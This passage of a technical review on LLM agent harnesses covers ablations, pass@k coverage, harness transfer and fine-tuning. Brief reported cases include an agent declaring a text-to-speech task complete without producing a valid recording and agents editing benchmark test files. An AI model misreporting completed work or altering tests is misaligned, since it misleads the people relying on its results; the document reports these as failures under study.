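The version of the paper from May 2026 covered seven environments and gave a different headline, an average relative gain of 88.5 percent over 126 combinations. A relative gain divides the improvement by the starting score, so it becomes enormous when the starting score is close to zero. In ALFWorld, Llama-xLAM-2-8B went from 0.9 to 11.9 percent, or from one solved task out of 109 to 13. It gained 11 percentage points and still failed almost nine tasks in ten. Its relative gain is

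$$\frac{13 - 1}{1} = 1{,}200\%$$

This row alone adds 9.5 points to an average over 126 combinations. Two other small models had relative gains of 1,400 and 1,467 percent in ALFWorld. With the scores in the current version of the paper, the average relative gain over the same 126 combinations is about 93 percent, but the median is only about 25 percent. Those three rows account for about a third of the average. The average gain in percentage points, 15.5, is less striking but much less affected by extreme rows like these.

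### The error bar on 20 tasks

The airline scores rest on 20 tasks. If a success rate $p$ comes from $n$ independent tasks, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

With the harness, Qwen3-4B-Instruct succeeded 60 percent of the time, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.6 \times 0.4 / 20} = 0.11$. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 21 percentage points, either way, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 81 percent.

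Xu and colleagues ran each of the 20 airline tasks three times, but runs of the same task tend to turn out alike. One can infer from the published scores that the model solved ten tasks every time, six never and four once or twice. The margin of error is still 20 points when calculated from the 20 task averages, while 60 independent results would narrow it to 12. If one treats the two scores as independent, the improvement from 35 to 60 percent is 25 points, plus or minus 24. Comparing the two scores task by task would probably narrow this margin.

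Sixteen models improved on the airline tasks, but six of them gained only one or two runs out of 60. The two models that did worse each lost two runs. Differences this small are not, on their own, evidence of a real effect. In ALFWorld, Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from solving 18 of 109 tasks to solving 96, a change far too large to be chance.

### What happens when one layer is missing

Xu and colleagues give the effects of removing one layer at a time as relative drops in Qwen3-4B-Instruct's accuracy. Converted into success rates, in percent, the results are:

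| Environment | No harness | Without contract | Without skill | Without action | Without trajectory | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 16.5 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 87.2 | 11.9 | 88.1 |
| WebShop | 29.5 | 43.5 | 44.5 | 42.5 | 33.5 | 45.5 |
| OS | 21.5 | 34.0 | 34.0 | 16.0 | 34.0 | 39.6 |
| DBBench | 44.0 | 54.0 | 63.0 | 62.0 | 62.0 | 65.0 |
| Airline | 35.0 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 23.0 | 58.0 | 60.0 |
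| Retail | 48.0 | 52.0 | 53.0 | 53.0 | 52.5 | 63.0 |
| Telecom | 25.8 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 80.9 | 57.4 | 90.0 |

In ALFWorld, accuracy without the trajectory layer falls to about 12 percent, below the 16.5 percent the model reaches with no harness. The difference is only five tasks and could be chance, but the other three layers do not improve accuracy there on their own. The same pattern appears in OS and airline when the action layer is removed.

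A harness with one layer missing can perform worse than no harness, probably because the layers were developed together and rely on each other. For example, one of the retail skills instructs the agent to make a change as soon as the customer has clearly confirmed it. That is good advice if the harness checks the call before it reaches the database, but it is riskier without that check.

In retail, removing any one layer lowers the score by 10 or 11 points, although the whole harness adds only 15, so the layers evidently work in combination. In DBBench, the losses from removing each of the four layers add up to 19 points out of a total gain of 21, so each layer's contribution is nearly separate. A small loss doesn't prove that a layer does nothing. Removing the contract, skill or action layer alone loses one ALFWorld task, but if two of them do the same job, each can make up for the other's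 removal.

*Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) found a similar dependence between parts of an evolved harness for a 9-billion-parameter model. With only the harness's ledger, the model did about as well as with no harness. Adding the harness's file of lessons raised the score on held-out tasks by 0.092. Removing most of the code that enforced rules made no measurable difference, unlike in Life-Harness's airline and OS tasks.

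*Harness^2* (2026) reports a more robust harness that raised Gemini 3.5 Flash's average score on a set of coding, web and office tasks from 72.4 with the original harness to 80.8. Removing the improved harness's skills lowered scores by 6.9 points on web tasks, and removing its scripts lowered them by 7.4 on office tasks, but every reduced version still beat the original. As the paper notes, these tests measure what a part contributes to the finished harness. A harness developed without that part might do the same job another way.

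### Models that gain little from a better harness

*Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the ability to improve a harness separately from the ability to use an improved one. Seven models edited harnesses and six attempted the tasks. The tasks were 500 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, 500 requests from MCP-Atlas that each need three to six calls to real tool servers, and 86 tasks from SkillsBench, without its curated skills. The editing model could change only skills, except in MCP-Atlas, where it could also change prompts and memories. It saw a run only after that run's score had been recorded.

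If $M(f)$ is the success rate of solver $f$ with the starting harness, and $M(f,e)$ is its success rate while model $e$ edits the harness, the gain is

$$\Delta(f,e) = M(f,e) - M(f)$$

An editor's score is its average gain over three solvers. A solver's score is its largest gain with any of three editors.

The choice of editor mattered little. The seven editors' average gains ranged from 5.9 to 8.2 points on SWE-bench Verified, and the spread was about 3 points on the other two benchmarks. The smallest editor, Qwen3.5-9B, did best on SkillsBench. In one task, Claude Opus 4.6 had to count job submissions in a stream of events and scored 0.67 because it left out a filtering step. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill for this task with the same five steps, and Opus scored 1.0 with either skill. The choice of editor may matter more for other kinds of edits, since it made a large difference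 when Lu and colleagues had models rewrite tool descriptions.

The solvers differed much more. For each benchmark, the table gives a solver's score with the starting harness and its best score with any of the three editors, in percent. The last two columns show how often it opened a skill on SkillsBench and then followed it:

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified | MCP-Atlas | SkillsBench | Opened a skill | Followed it |
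|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 to 8.0 | 3.6 to 4.6 | 0.0 to 5.8 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7 to 40.0 | 25.0 to 29.3 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2 to 42.0 | 28.0 to 35.0 | 0.0 to 7.0 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0 to 68.4 | 42.4 to 46.0 | 5.8 to 20.9 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2 to 76.0 | 54.0 to 57.2 | 24.4 to 27.9 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2 to 76.8 | 61.0 to 64.6 | 25.6 to 31.4 | 96% | 76% |

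On the first two benchmarks, mid-strength models gained most. The strongest already solved most of the software problems, which left less to gain. The pattern is less clear on SkillsBench, where the weakest model gained as much as the strongest. Picking the best of three editors also makes the gains look larger. Haiku gained 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified with one editor, but scored slightly below its starting rate with the other two.

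Lin, Wu and colleagues give two reasons for the small gains of weak models. Qwen3-32B often didn't open a skill, and when it did, it seldom followed the skill to the end. In one task, the skill listed alternatives to use if the first text-to-speech method failed. The first step failed because a file was missing, but the agent tried none of the alternatives and later declared the task complete without a valid recording. On a scale from 0 to 1, Qwen3-32B's adherence fell from 0.52 just after it opened a skill to 0.13 at the end of the run, while Opus's fell only from 0.89 to 0.80. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged adherence without seeing the models' names, but it was also one of the solvers in the study, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

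### Why Life-Harness helped a weak model anyway

Life-Harness more than doubled Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average on AgentBench, even though the model is much smaller than Qwen3-32B. This may be because much of Life-Harness is code that acts on the model's output, so it can help even a model that doesn't follow advice.

One failure in Lin, Wu and colleagues' study supports this. Qwen3-32B identified the right skill but put the request to open it in the same action as its analysis and plan. The harness accepted only one item per action, so it rejected the whole action, and the skill never reached the model's input. An action layer could have extracted the request. Life-Harness avoids this problem by inserting the skill itself. The May version of Xu and colleagues' paper also compared Life-Harness with optimising the prompt alone and found that prompt optimisation brought only modest gains.

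Llama-xLAM-2-8B made little use of the harness's proposals in ALFWorld, but it improved from 24.3 to 63.0 percent in DBBench, where code repairs its SQL and answers. In OS, it rose only from 13.9 to 16.0 percent, even though code repairs malformed calls there.

*HarnessX* (2026) describes another system that can edit code as well as text, and again the weakest model often gained most. In ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B gained 44.0 points, GPT-5.4 gained 20.9 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained 11.2. Each gain is the difference between the starting score and the best score from up to 15 rounds, measured on the same tasks that the system used to improve the harness, so these figures probably overstate the benefit. In WebShop, however, Qwen3.5-9B gained least.

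The explanation can't be complete, because some of the most useful parts of Life-Harness are text. Removing the contract layer causes the largest loss in DBBench, while in telecom the largest loss comes from removing the trajectory layer, which only adds notes to tool results in that environment. Qwen3-4B-Instruct must therefore have followed some written advice. The timing may have helped, since these notes arrive when the model needs them, while a skill opened at the start has to guide a long run. The tasks also differed. Qwen3-32B solved only 3.6 percent of the software problems unaided, and it may have been unable to solve many of the others with any harness.

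Running the same weak models with only Life-Harness's text, and then with only its code, would show how much each contributes.

### When a better model makes a layer unnecessary

A harness tuned to one model's weaknesses can become outdated when the model changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to finish work early as its context window filled up, so Anthropic's harness periodically cleared the window and started a new agent with notes from the previous one. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer had this problem, and the resets became "dead weight", according to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026).

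In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, Anthropic reports a much larger later cut, which removed more than 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5 with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. gentic.news quotes a warning from Anthropic's migration documents that skills written for earlier models are often too prescriptive for Fable 5 and "can degrade output quality". In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic's Thariq Shihipar similarly favors using fewer examples because they tend to constrain a model that is more imaginative than the examples.

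Product Compass' *Claude Fable 5 Prompting* captured the prompts that Claude Code sends and found that Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 received a version about 70 percent shorter than the full 2,094-word prompt that Sonnet 5 and Haiku 4.5 still received. A team that uses several models may therefore need several versions of its written rules.

Anthropic's accounts concern its own products, but outside evidence supports the same conclusion. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) gave agents 24 hours to build machine-learning systems for tasks from MLE-bench, which awards medals according to human leaderboards. Every harness had the same hardware and time. A single long session with a few simple tools matched or beat four elaborate harnesses with every frontier model they tested. An elaborate harness did better on average only with the smaller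 Gemma 4 31B, and the confidence intervals for those medal rates overlap.

By far the largest gain came from letting the model open files and run code itself instead of returning a finished script as text. A more complex harness could perform worse. On 14 tasks, a single agent won medals in 55.7 percent of its attempts, while three parallel agents that could message each other won them in 33.3 percent.

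Life-Harness's comparison with AgentSquare, an earlier method that assembles an agent from standard modules, shows the same shift within one environment, ALFWorld. AgentSquare raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from 16.5 to 29.4 percent there but lowered Qwen3.6-27B from 90.8 to 73.4 percent.

Other parts of a harness become more useful as models improve. One example is compaction, where the model summarises its earlier work to free space in its context window. On BrowseComp, a test of web research, Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 43 percent however much compaction Anthropic allowed it, while Opus 4.5 reached 68 percent and Opus 4.6 reached 84 percent with the same setup. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) similarly distinguishes detailed skills and retrieval tricks, which tend to become unnecessary, from parts that manage context. The need for the latter doesn't obviously depend on the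 model's strength, since a task longer than the context window will always need some harness.

Security rules shouldn't depend on a model's weakness. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* points out that giving an agent an access token with limited permissions assumes something about what the agent can't do with it. Anthropic instead keeps tokens out of the environment where the agent's code runs, which works however capable the model becomes. An airline likewise still needs its check on travel certificates after it switches to a better model, even if the check rarely blocks anything.

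### How to test a layer for removal

In a post from March 2026, Anthropic describes simplifying a harness that builds whole applications. One agent planned the work, a second wrote the code in a series of short sprints, and a third tested the result. A radically simplified version performed worse than the original, and it was unclear which of the missing parts had mattered. The developer then removed one part at a time. With Opus 4.6, the sprints were no longer necessary, but without the planner the applications had fewer features. The tester was still worth its cost for work at the edge of the model's ability. In a music program, for instance, it found that the record button didn't record anything.

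Judgements like these suit a single application, but a harness that handles many similar tasks allows a statistical test. Brilliantov and colleagues compare two versions task by task and calculate a confidence interval for the difference. The interval matters because "no significant loss" may only mean that the test was too small. Let $d$ be the share of tasks whose result changes, in either direction, when the layer is removed. If the two versions score the same on $n$ tasks with one run each, ruling out a loss greater than $m$ with 95 percent confidence takes roughly

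$$n \geq d\left(\frac{1.645}{m}\right)^2$$

If 10 percent of the results change ($d = 0.1$), ruling out a loss of more than 5 points ($m = 0.05$) takes about 110 tasks. If 20 percent change, it takes about 220. With only 20 tasks and $d = 0.1$, a test could only rule out losses greater than about 12 points.

The test tasks should also be new to the harness. In *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling*, removing the exit gate from a 4-billion-parameter model's harness did not hurt performance on the development tasks. On held-out tasks, however, the score fell by 0.077, and the share of runs that delivered a result fell from 88 to 73 percent.

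Layers can compensate for or depend on each other, so likely groups are worth testing as well as single layers. Several similar rules may do more harm together than their individual effects would suggest. In a telecom test, *HarnessX* added reminders one at a time to Sonnet 4.6's harness. Compliance with the rules first rose from 89.5 to 100 percent, then slipped to 94.7, and fell to 80.7 with the sixth reminder because the rules had begun to conflict. The system recovered after it replaced the reminders with a structural change.

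Before removing a check in code, a developer can let it run without blocking anything and record what it would have blocked. If it would mostly have stopped valid actions, it should be removed. If it would have stopped nothing, the decision depends on what it guards against. A check that prevents one wrong refund in 10,000 conversations will look useless in a test with 200 tasks, but keeping it adds almost no overhead. By contrast, a written rule that the model no longer needs takes up space in every input.

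## Where a harness cannot repair a lack of capability

A harness can make an agent succeed more often on a task that the model sometimes solves. If the model never solves the task, rules and checks alone will not help, because the model's weights stay the same. The harness then has to supply information, do some of the computation in code, or allow more attempts.

Suppose a task takes ten steps and the agent gets each one right 74 percent of the time, independently of the others. Only about 5 percent of its runs succeed, since $0.74^{10} \approx 0.05$. If clearer tool descriptions and action checks raise the rate per step to 93 percent, about half the runs succeed. But if the model still always gets one step wrong, every run fails, however reliable the other nine become.

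*Elicitation or Expansion?* (Kim, Seo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes elicitation, in which an agent succeeds more often on tasks it could already solve, from expansion, in which it solves tasks it could not solve before. A higher success rate can come from either.

### Measuring reach with repeated attempts

Running each task many times with the old harness and the new one can distinguish the two. For $c$ successes in $n$ attempts, the pass@k estimate is $1 - \binom{n-c}{k} / \binom{n}{k}$. The fraction is the share of possible selections of $k$ attempts that contain no success. With three successes in 64 attempts, pass@8 is 33.5 percent. The simpler formula, $1-(1-c/n)^k$, gives 31.9 percent here and is too low on average. Coverage is pass@k at a large $k$, averaged over all tasks, and measures the share of tasks that the agent solves at least once.

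The same improvement can look very different at different values of $k$:

| True success rate of one attempt | pass@1 | pass@8 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 5% | 5% | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 50% | 50% | 99.6% | 100.0% |

Raising the success rate per attempt from 5 to 50 percent is elicitation, since it multiplies pass@1 by ten but adds less than four points to pass@64. Raising it from 0.1 to 5 percent adds only about five points to pass@1 but lifts pass@64 from 6 to 96 percent, so measuring only pass@1 would miss most of the improvement.

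No number of failures proves that a task is impossible for a model. After 128 failures in a row, the true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 2.3 percent. In practice, "out of reach" means that the model did not succeed within a stated number of attempts.

### More reliable answers, but little new coverage

In a comparison published in October 2026, Kim and colleagues used Meta-Harness, with Claude Opus 5 as the editing model, to revise harnesses for several frozen solvers. They then ran every test task 64 or 128 times. They also ran a stronger alternative in the original harness, either a larger model or the same model with more reasoning.

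Three of the tests were classification tasks with no environment to act in. Symptom2Disease requires a diagnosis from a description of symptoms, LawBench the criminal charges that fit a case, and USPTO the starting chemicals of a reaction. The original harness showed GPT-OSS-20B a random selection of solved examples, while the new one picked relevant examples from the same pool. The results, in percent, were:

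| | 20B, original harness | 20B, new harness | 120B, original harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptom2Disease, pass@1 | 82.1 | 84.7 | 85.1 |
| Symptom2Disease, pass@64 | 95.8 | 94.8 | 95.8 |
| LawBench, pass@1 | 18.9 | 44.0 | 28.0 |
| LawBench, pass@64 | 53.0 | 56.0 | 60.0 |
| USPTO, pass@1 | 6.3 | 9.6 | 16.9 |
| USPTO, pass@64 | 28.0 | 32.0 | 35.0 |

With the new harness, the small model scored 16 points higher on LawBench than a model six times its size. The lead disappeared with 11 attempts, and with 64 attempts the larger model was four points ahead.

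Most of the new harness's improvement on LawBench was elicitation, meaning that the model more reliably solved tasks it could already solve. Of the 100 test tasks, the model solved 53 at least once with the original harness. With the new harness, it solved 49 of those and seven others at least once. The 49 tasks solved with both harnesses account for 21.02 of the 25.14 points gained at pass@1, and their average success rate rose from about 37 to 80 percent.

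Still, the seven new tasks went from no success in 64 attempts to an average success rate of about 66 percent, which is hard to attribute to luck. Relevant examples are a form of information, and the original harness supplied them only by chance, so this may be a small case of expansion. However, the net gain in coverage depended on rebuilding the store of examples for each attempt, as the new harness normally does. When Kim and colleagues built the store once and reused it, pass@1 hardly changed, but pass@64 fell back to 53 percent.

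The Symptom2Disease coverage figures are almost no evidence of ability. Kim and colleagues checked that both harnesses beat random guessing at four and eight attempts, but their formula implies 22 possible diagnoses, and 64 random guesses among 22 would include the right one 95 percent of the time. Coverage is informative only when lucky guesses are rare, as on LawBench and USPTO, where the model has to compose its answer.

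Elicitation can make a large difference. Someone who needs one answer per case would do better on LawBench with the small model and the new harness. The larger model's wider coverage helps only someone who can collect many answers and recognise the right one.

A new harness can also reduce an agent's coverage. When Kim and colleagues tried the classification harness on three other datasets, coverage fell by 6 to 11 points. One dataset contains messages to a bank, each with exactly one correct label. The harness selected a prompt that allowed several labels, which suits legal cases with more than one charge, and the model sometimes gave two.

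### Hard questions and hard tasks

Agents that can search or act have more room for expansion, because a better action can bring back new information. Kim and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on 300 HotPotQA questions and with GPT-OSS-120B on 168 AppWorld tasks. These are the coverage figures after 128 attempts on the tasks that the benchmarks label as hard:

| | Original harness | New harnesses | Stronger alternative |
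|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 70.7% | 70.7–73.2% | 78.0% (Qwen3-32B) |
| AppWorld | 82.5% | 88.9–92.1% | 92.1% (more reasoning) |

On HotPotQA, the new harnesses made the small model more reliable but barely increased the range of questions it could answer. A further search for harnesses, which gave more weight to hard questions, raised pass@1 on those questions from 56.9 to 59.3 percent, almost matching the larger model's 59.5 percent, but coverage did not change. Raising the limits from four model calls and two searches per attempt to 12 of each did not help either, with average coverage of all questions at 87.2 percent, compared with 87.8 percent under the tighter limits.

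The evidence from the hard questions is limited, because the percentages imply that there were only 41 of them. The original harness solved 29, the new ones solved 29 or 30, and the larger model solved 32. All 40 harnesses from one search scored below the larger model at every number of attempts, but they were tested on the same 41 questions, so they aren't 40 independent confirmations. A larger model also doesn't always cover more questions. On the full set, GPT-OSS-20B with a new harness covered 89.0 percent, while GPT-OSS-120B with the original harness covered 85.3 percent.

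AppWorld is a clearer case of expansion. Judging by the percentages, it has 63 hard tasks, and coverage rose from 52 to 56 with one new harness and to 58 with another, which matched the same model's result at a higher reasoning setting.

Part of any such gain can come from how answers are scored. Under HotPotQA's exact-match rule, the answer "Marcy Playground was formed first" is wrong because the reference answer is just "Marcy Playground". Qwen3-32B scored below Qwen3-8B under that rule. Kim and colleagues instead counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference and a language model confirmed it, and the larger model then scored higher. Under exact match, a harness that only shortened answers would have seemed to make the model more knowledgeable.

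### The George Litto question

One HotPotQA question depended on knowing who produced the film *Blow Out*. The original harness searched once, had the model write a second query, and searched again. The second query only restated the question, so the search did not return the article on George Litto, the producer, in any of the 128 runs. The agent reported that the sources did not mention the producer.

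The new harness had the model search for the item that the first search identified as the link between the documents. The model found the article in 125 of 128 runs and answered correctly in 122.

Measured by coverage, this is expansion, because the agent went from never answering the question correctly to nearly always doing so. Yet Qwen3-8B's weights were the same, and it could evidently read the article and answer once the article was in its input. Anyone reading the failed runs could have seen that the model lacked the article, because the necessary fact appeared nowhere in its input. If the article had been there in all 128 runs and the answer had still been wrong, a better query would not have helped.

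### Eight programming languages and three models

Kim and colleagues measured how far an agent's reach changed, while *One Recipe, Many Harnesses* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, August 2026) examined which mistakes disappeared. The study used software problems in eight programming languages and three frozen models. For each pairing of language and model, the model started with a harness that was little more than a shell and revised it over three rounds on 20 problems. Yang and colleagues then tested the final harness on up to 50 other problems, with three attempts at each.

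The study looked for recoverable execution defects, which are mistakes that an agent was already able to avoid and that a rule stated in advance would prevent. Three were common enough to track: editing a test file, submitting code that does not compile, and submitting without running the relevant test.

Editing a test file was fatal because of how the benchmark grades. The grader adds its own hidden tests to the agent's work, and if the agent has changed the same files, the two sets of changes conflict and no test runs. Claude Haiku 4.5 did this in 16 of its 18 failed C++ runs in the first round, often after writing a correct repair. The success rates on held-out problems, before and after the harness was revised, were (in percent):

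| Language | Claude Haiku 4.5 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GPT-5 mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| C++ | 12.9 to 87.1 | 34.3 to 65.7 | 22.9 to 27.1 |
| Java | 2.9 to 82.9 | 24.3 to 54.3 | 22.9 to 28.6 |
| C | 30.0 to 81.7 | 38.3 to 65.0 | 28.3 to 36.7 |
| JavaScript | 31.5 to 75.9 | 38.9 to 59.3 | 33.3 to 31.5 |
| TypeScript | 34.6 to 86.5 | 44.2 to 63.5 | 46.2 to 44.2 |
| Rust | 11.1 to 72.2 | 18.5 to 35.2 | 24.1 to 20.4 |
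| Go | 13.0 to 37.0 | 18.5 to 33.3 | 22.2 to 22.2 |
| Python | 75.0 to 73.2 | 73.2 to 66.1 | 67.9 to 67.9 |

Haiku's gain of 80 points in Java is not evidence that it learned to repair harder bugs. Across all combinations, the new harnesses did better on 256 problems, and in 88 percent of these the agent had previously edited a test file or broken the build. Among the mistakes they could detect, Yang and colleagues found no case where the harness enabled a repair that the model could not otherwise have written.

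Where such mistakes were rare, the harness did not help. In Python they affected only 5.6 percent of runs, and none of the three models improved. GPT-5 mini made few of them in any language, and none of the changes in its results were statistically significant. It still had room to improve, since it was the weakest of the three models in a widely used hand-written harness. In its remaining failures, it mostly could not find the faulty code or write a correct repair, and a rule such as "run the test first" does not fix either problem.

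GPT-5 mini also edited its own harness, so poor editing may instead explain its results. Yang and colleagues tested the effect of the editor only with DeepSeek's model on Go problems, where three very different editors led to scores between 33.3 and 35.6 percent. That makes poor editing a less likely cause, but they did not try a stronger editor with GPT-5 mini.

The size of the gains also depends on the grader. In ordinary software work, a reviewer can simply undo an unwanted change to a test file, and a correct repair would not score zero because of it. Three attempts per problem are too few to measure coverage, so this study cannot rule out some expansion of coverage among the 12 percent of improvements that it leaves unexplained.

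Yang and colleagues also tested whether automatic editing could add a fact to the harness that general good practice would not supply. They blocked the tests in a way that produced an error message naming the remedy. The editing model could have stored that remedy in the harness, but it wrote its usual advice about checking one's work, and the scores did not improve. So although a harness can hold a missing fact, automatic editing may not find it.

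### Moving a harness to another language

If the harnesses mainly instil good habits, they should be partly reusable. To find out, Yang and colleagues took five languages and ran DeepSeek's model in each with the harnesses built for the other four. They measured how much of the gain carried over:

$$\rho = \frac{u - m}{n - m}$$

$m$ is the success rate with the minimal harness, $n$ the rate with the harness built for that language, and $u$ the rate with the borrowed one. A value of 1 means the borrowed harness did as well as the one built for that language.

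The borrowed harness helped in 18 of 20 pairs, with an average $\rho$ of 0.63, but fell short of the native one in 14. Ten general rules distilled from all the harnesses matched the native harness in Go and JavaScript but recovered only 48 to 68 percent of the gain in TypeScript, C++ and Java, which depend more on particular build tools.

The worst pair was a JavaScript harness used for TypeScript, with a $\rho$ of −2.30. Given the scores in the table above, that means a success rate of about zero, down from 44 percent with the minimal harness. The JavaScript harness had a rule to run the failing test but none to check that the code compiles, because JavaScript doesn't need that step. TypeScript's test programs often ignore type errors, while the grader rejects them, so the agent submitted code that passed its own test but could not be built. The same harness worked well for C++, where running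 a test requires compiling the program.

A developer could easily mistake a collapse like this for a lack of ability in the model. Before drawing that conclusion about an agent in a new environment, the developer should run it once with a minimal harness.

### The same harness with weak and strong models

Life-Harness's results on AppWorld show what happens when the task itself demands more. The agent has to write code that works across several applications. There are 57 held-out tasks, so each is worth 1.75 points. These are seven of the 18 models that Xu and colleagues tested (success rates in percent):

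| Model | Without harness | With harness |
|---|---|---|
| xLAM-2-3B | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 1.8 | 5.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 8.8 | 17.5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 36.8 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 54.4 | 73.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 61.4 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 70.2 | 82.5 |

In AppWorld, a harness raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct from one solved task to three, whereas in ALFWorld a harness had raised it from 18 to 96. Replacing the model with the newer Qwen3.5-4B, without a harness, raises the AppWorld score by 35 points.

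On AppWorld, the six reasoning models gained more on average than the twelve others, 8.8 points against 3.5. In the other seven environments, they gained less. One would expect this if the harness removes obstacles to using an ability that the weaker models mostly lack.

The harness may also have helped weak models little because Xu and colleagues developed it from runs of Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which almost never completed an AppWorld task. Those runs contain few examples of what goes wrong late in a task and even fewer of how to finish one. A harness built from a stronger model's runs might help the weak models more, although xLAM-2-3B's score of zero gives little reason to expect this.

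### Tools that extend what a frozen model can do

The strongest evidence that a frozen model can go beyond its unaided limits comes from tools that compute. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, prove this for a simple case. Suppose the solution must contain a string of $m$ bits that looks random and that only a tool can produce. If a model with the tool writes the complete solution $y$ with probability $p(y)$, the same model without it has to guess the string, so its probability is

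$$q(y) = p(y) \cdot 2^{-m}$$

With 20 bits, the chance is about a million times smaller. This string is missing information, since no amount of thought would reveal it. Lin and Xu's other argument is closer to everyday work. A program of a few dozen tokens can check ten million numbers, while a model that wrote out every check in words would run out of space long before the end.

Lin and Xu also tested Qwen3-8B on 512 very hard mathematics problems, with 256 attempts at each. The model solved 15.4 percent of the problems only with a Python interpreter and 1.8 percent only without one. But they had also trained the version with the interpreter, so the difference can't be attributed to the tool alone. *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) avoids this by prompting a model to use code without training it to do so. The model's pass@k was clearly higher with code than in plain text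 on all four mathematics benchmarks.

Information from outside can have a similar effect. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), a frozen agent kept a memory of which answers had been right and of the corrections it received afterwards. It then solved 22 of 84 tasks it had not solved before. The corrections gave it knowledge it had lacked, much as the article on George Litto did.

*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini, in a harness that people kept improving, became the first AI system to complete Pokémon Blue, and that it also completed Pokémon Crystal and a difficult version of Yellow. The people who revised the harness may have put some of their own knowledge of the games into it, so the result shows what the model and the revised harness can do together.

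In ARC-AGI-3, no person has to supply the knowledge, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored far higher once it could write its own tools. In a post also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten found that skills saved during play accounted for 62 percent of an agent's actions. The gains vary, however. In *Workspace Optimization* (Sarafian, Kaplun and colleagues, 2026), agents built a working model of each game in code, which raised the best comparable score only from 36 to 38.4 percent.

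These results are compatible with those of Kim and Yang and their colleagues. An agent in an unfamiliar game learns the rules by playing, and code stores them and does the repetitive work, so the system gains both information and computation. But the model still has to choose useful experiments and write tools that work, which a weak model may be unable to do. An extra tool can even do harm. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, harness evolution raised Haiku's score from 11.1 to 22.2 percent, but when Haiku also had a tool for finding duplicated code, harness evolution lowered the score from 11.1 to 9.3 percent.

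### Recognising a capability gap

No single sign is conclusive, but a lack of capability becomes likely when several of these occur together:

- The agent fails a task in dozens of attempts, and a more lenient scorer does not change the result.
- The model's input contains every fact it needs, and the environment accepts its actions, but its decisions are wrong.
- New versions of the harness raise pass@1 while coverage of the hard tasks stays where it was.
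- A stronger model solves the same tasks in the same harness.

The best remedy depends on what the failed runs have in common:

| What the failed runs show | What to try first |
|---|---|
| A necessary fact never reaches the model | Better search, a lookup tool or a memory of corrections |
| The method is right, but a long calculation goes wrong | A tool that runs code |
| The agent succeeds occasionally, and a test can recognise success | More attempts |
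| The facts are there, but the model draws the wrong conclusion | More reasoning, then a stronger model |
| No available model solves the task | Training on similar tasks, or handing the task to a person |

The number of attempts an agent needs grows quickly as its success rate falls. For a 95 percent chance of at least one success, it needs 59 attempts if it succeeds 5 percent of the time, 299 at 1 percent and about 3,000 at 0.1 percent. These figures assume that a failed attempt does no damage.

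A higher reasoning setting is usually the easiest change to test, since it requires no new code. On hard AppWorld tasks, it expanded the range of tasks the agent could solve as much as the best new harness did. Switching to a stronger model is nearly as simple, but another harness is worth trying first, because *How good is your harness?* estimates that on Terminal-Bench 2.0, choosing the best harness raises the score about as much as choosing the best model. A developer can compare the stronger model and the other harness on the hard tasks alone, with as many attempts as the finished product will allow.

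When a harness can't make up for a missing capability, the model's weights have to change. This usually means training, although in *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) an AI agent wrote new abilities, such as adding 30-digit numbers, directly into a model's weights. The harness still matters when a model is trained. *The Interplay of Harness Design and Post-Training in LLM Agents* found that adding a harness only after training provides little of the benefit of training with it, and that a smaller model gained nothing from training without one.

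## Harness or fine-tuning: what each changes, costs and achieves

Developers who fine-tune a model mainly use three kinds of training.

In supervised training, the developer collects good example runs and adjusts the weights so that the actions in them become more probable. Distillation works similarly, but the examples come from a stronger model, and the smaller model may also learn to match the stronger one's probabilities for each token. In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts and their scores. A widely used version is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model attempts the same task several times. If attempt $i$ earns the reward $r_i$, and the group has the mean $\bar r$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$, then the attempt's advantage is

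$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Training makes the tokens in attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

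LoRA, a popular fine-tuning method, leaves the model's original weights unchanged and trains small additional matrices, which a developer can later remove.

### The two methods by criterion

| | Harness | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Often 20 to 100 training tasks, with records of the runs | Good example runs, or a reliable score and often tens of thousands of attempts |
| One-off cost | Often tens or hundreds of dollars when a model does the editing | Usually higher for reinforcement learning |
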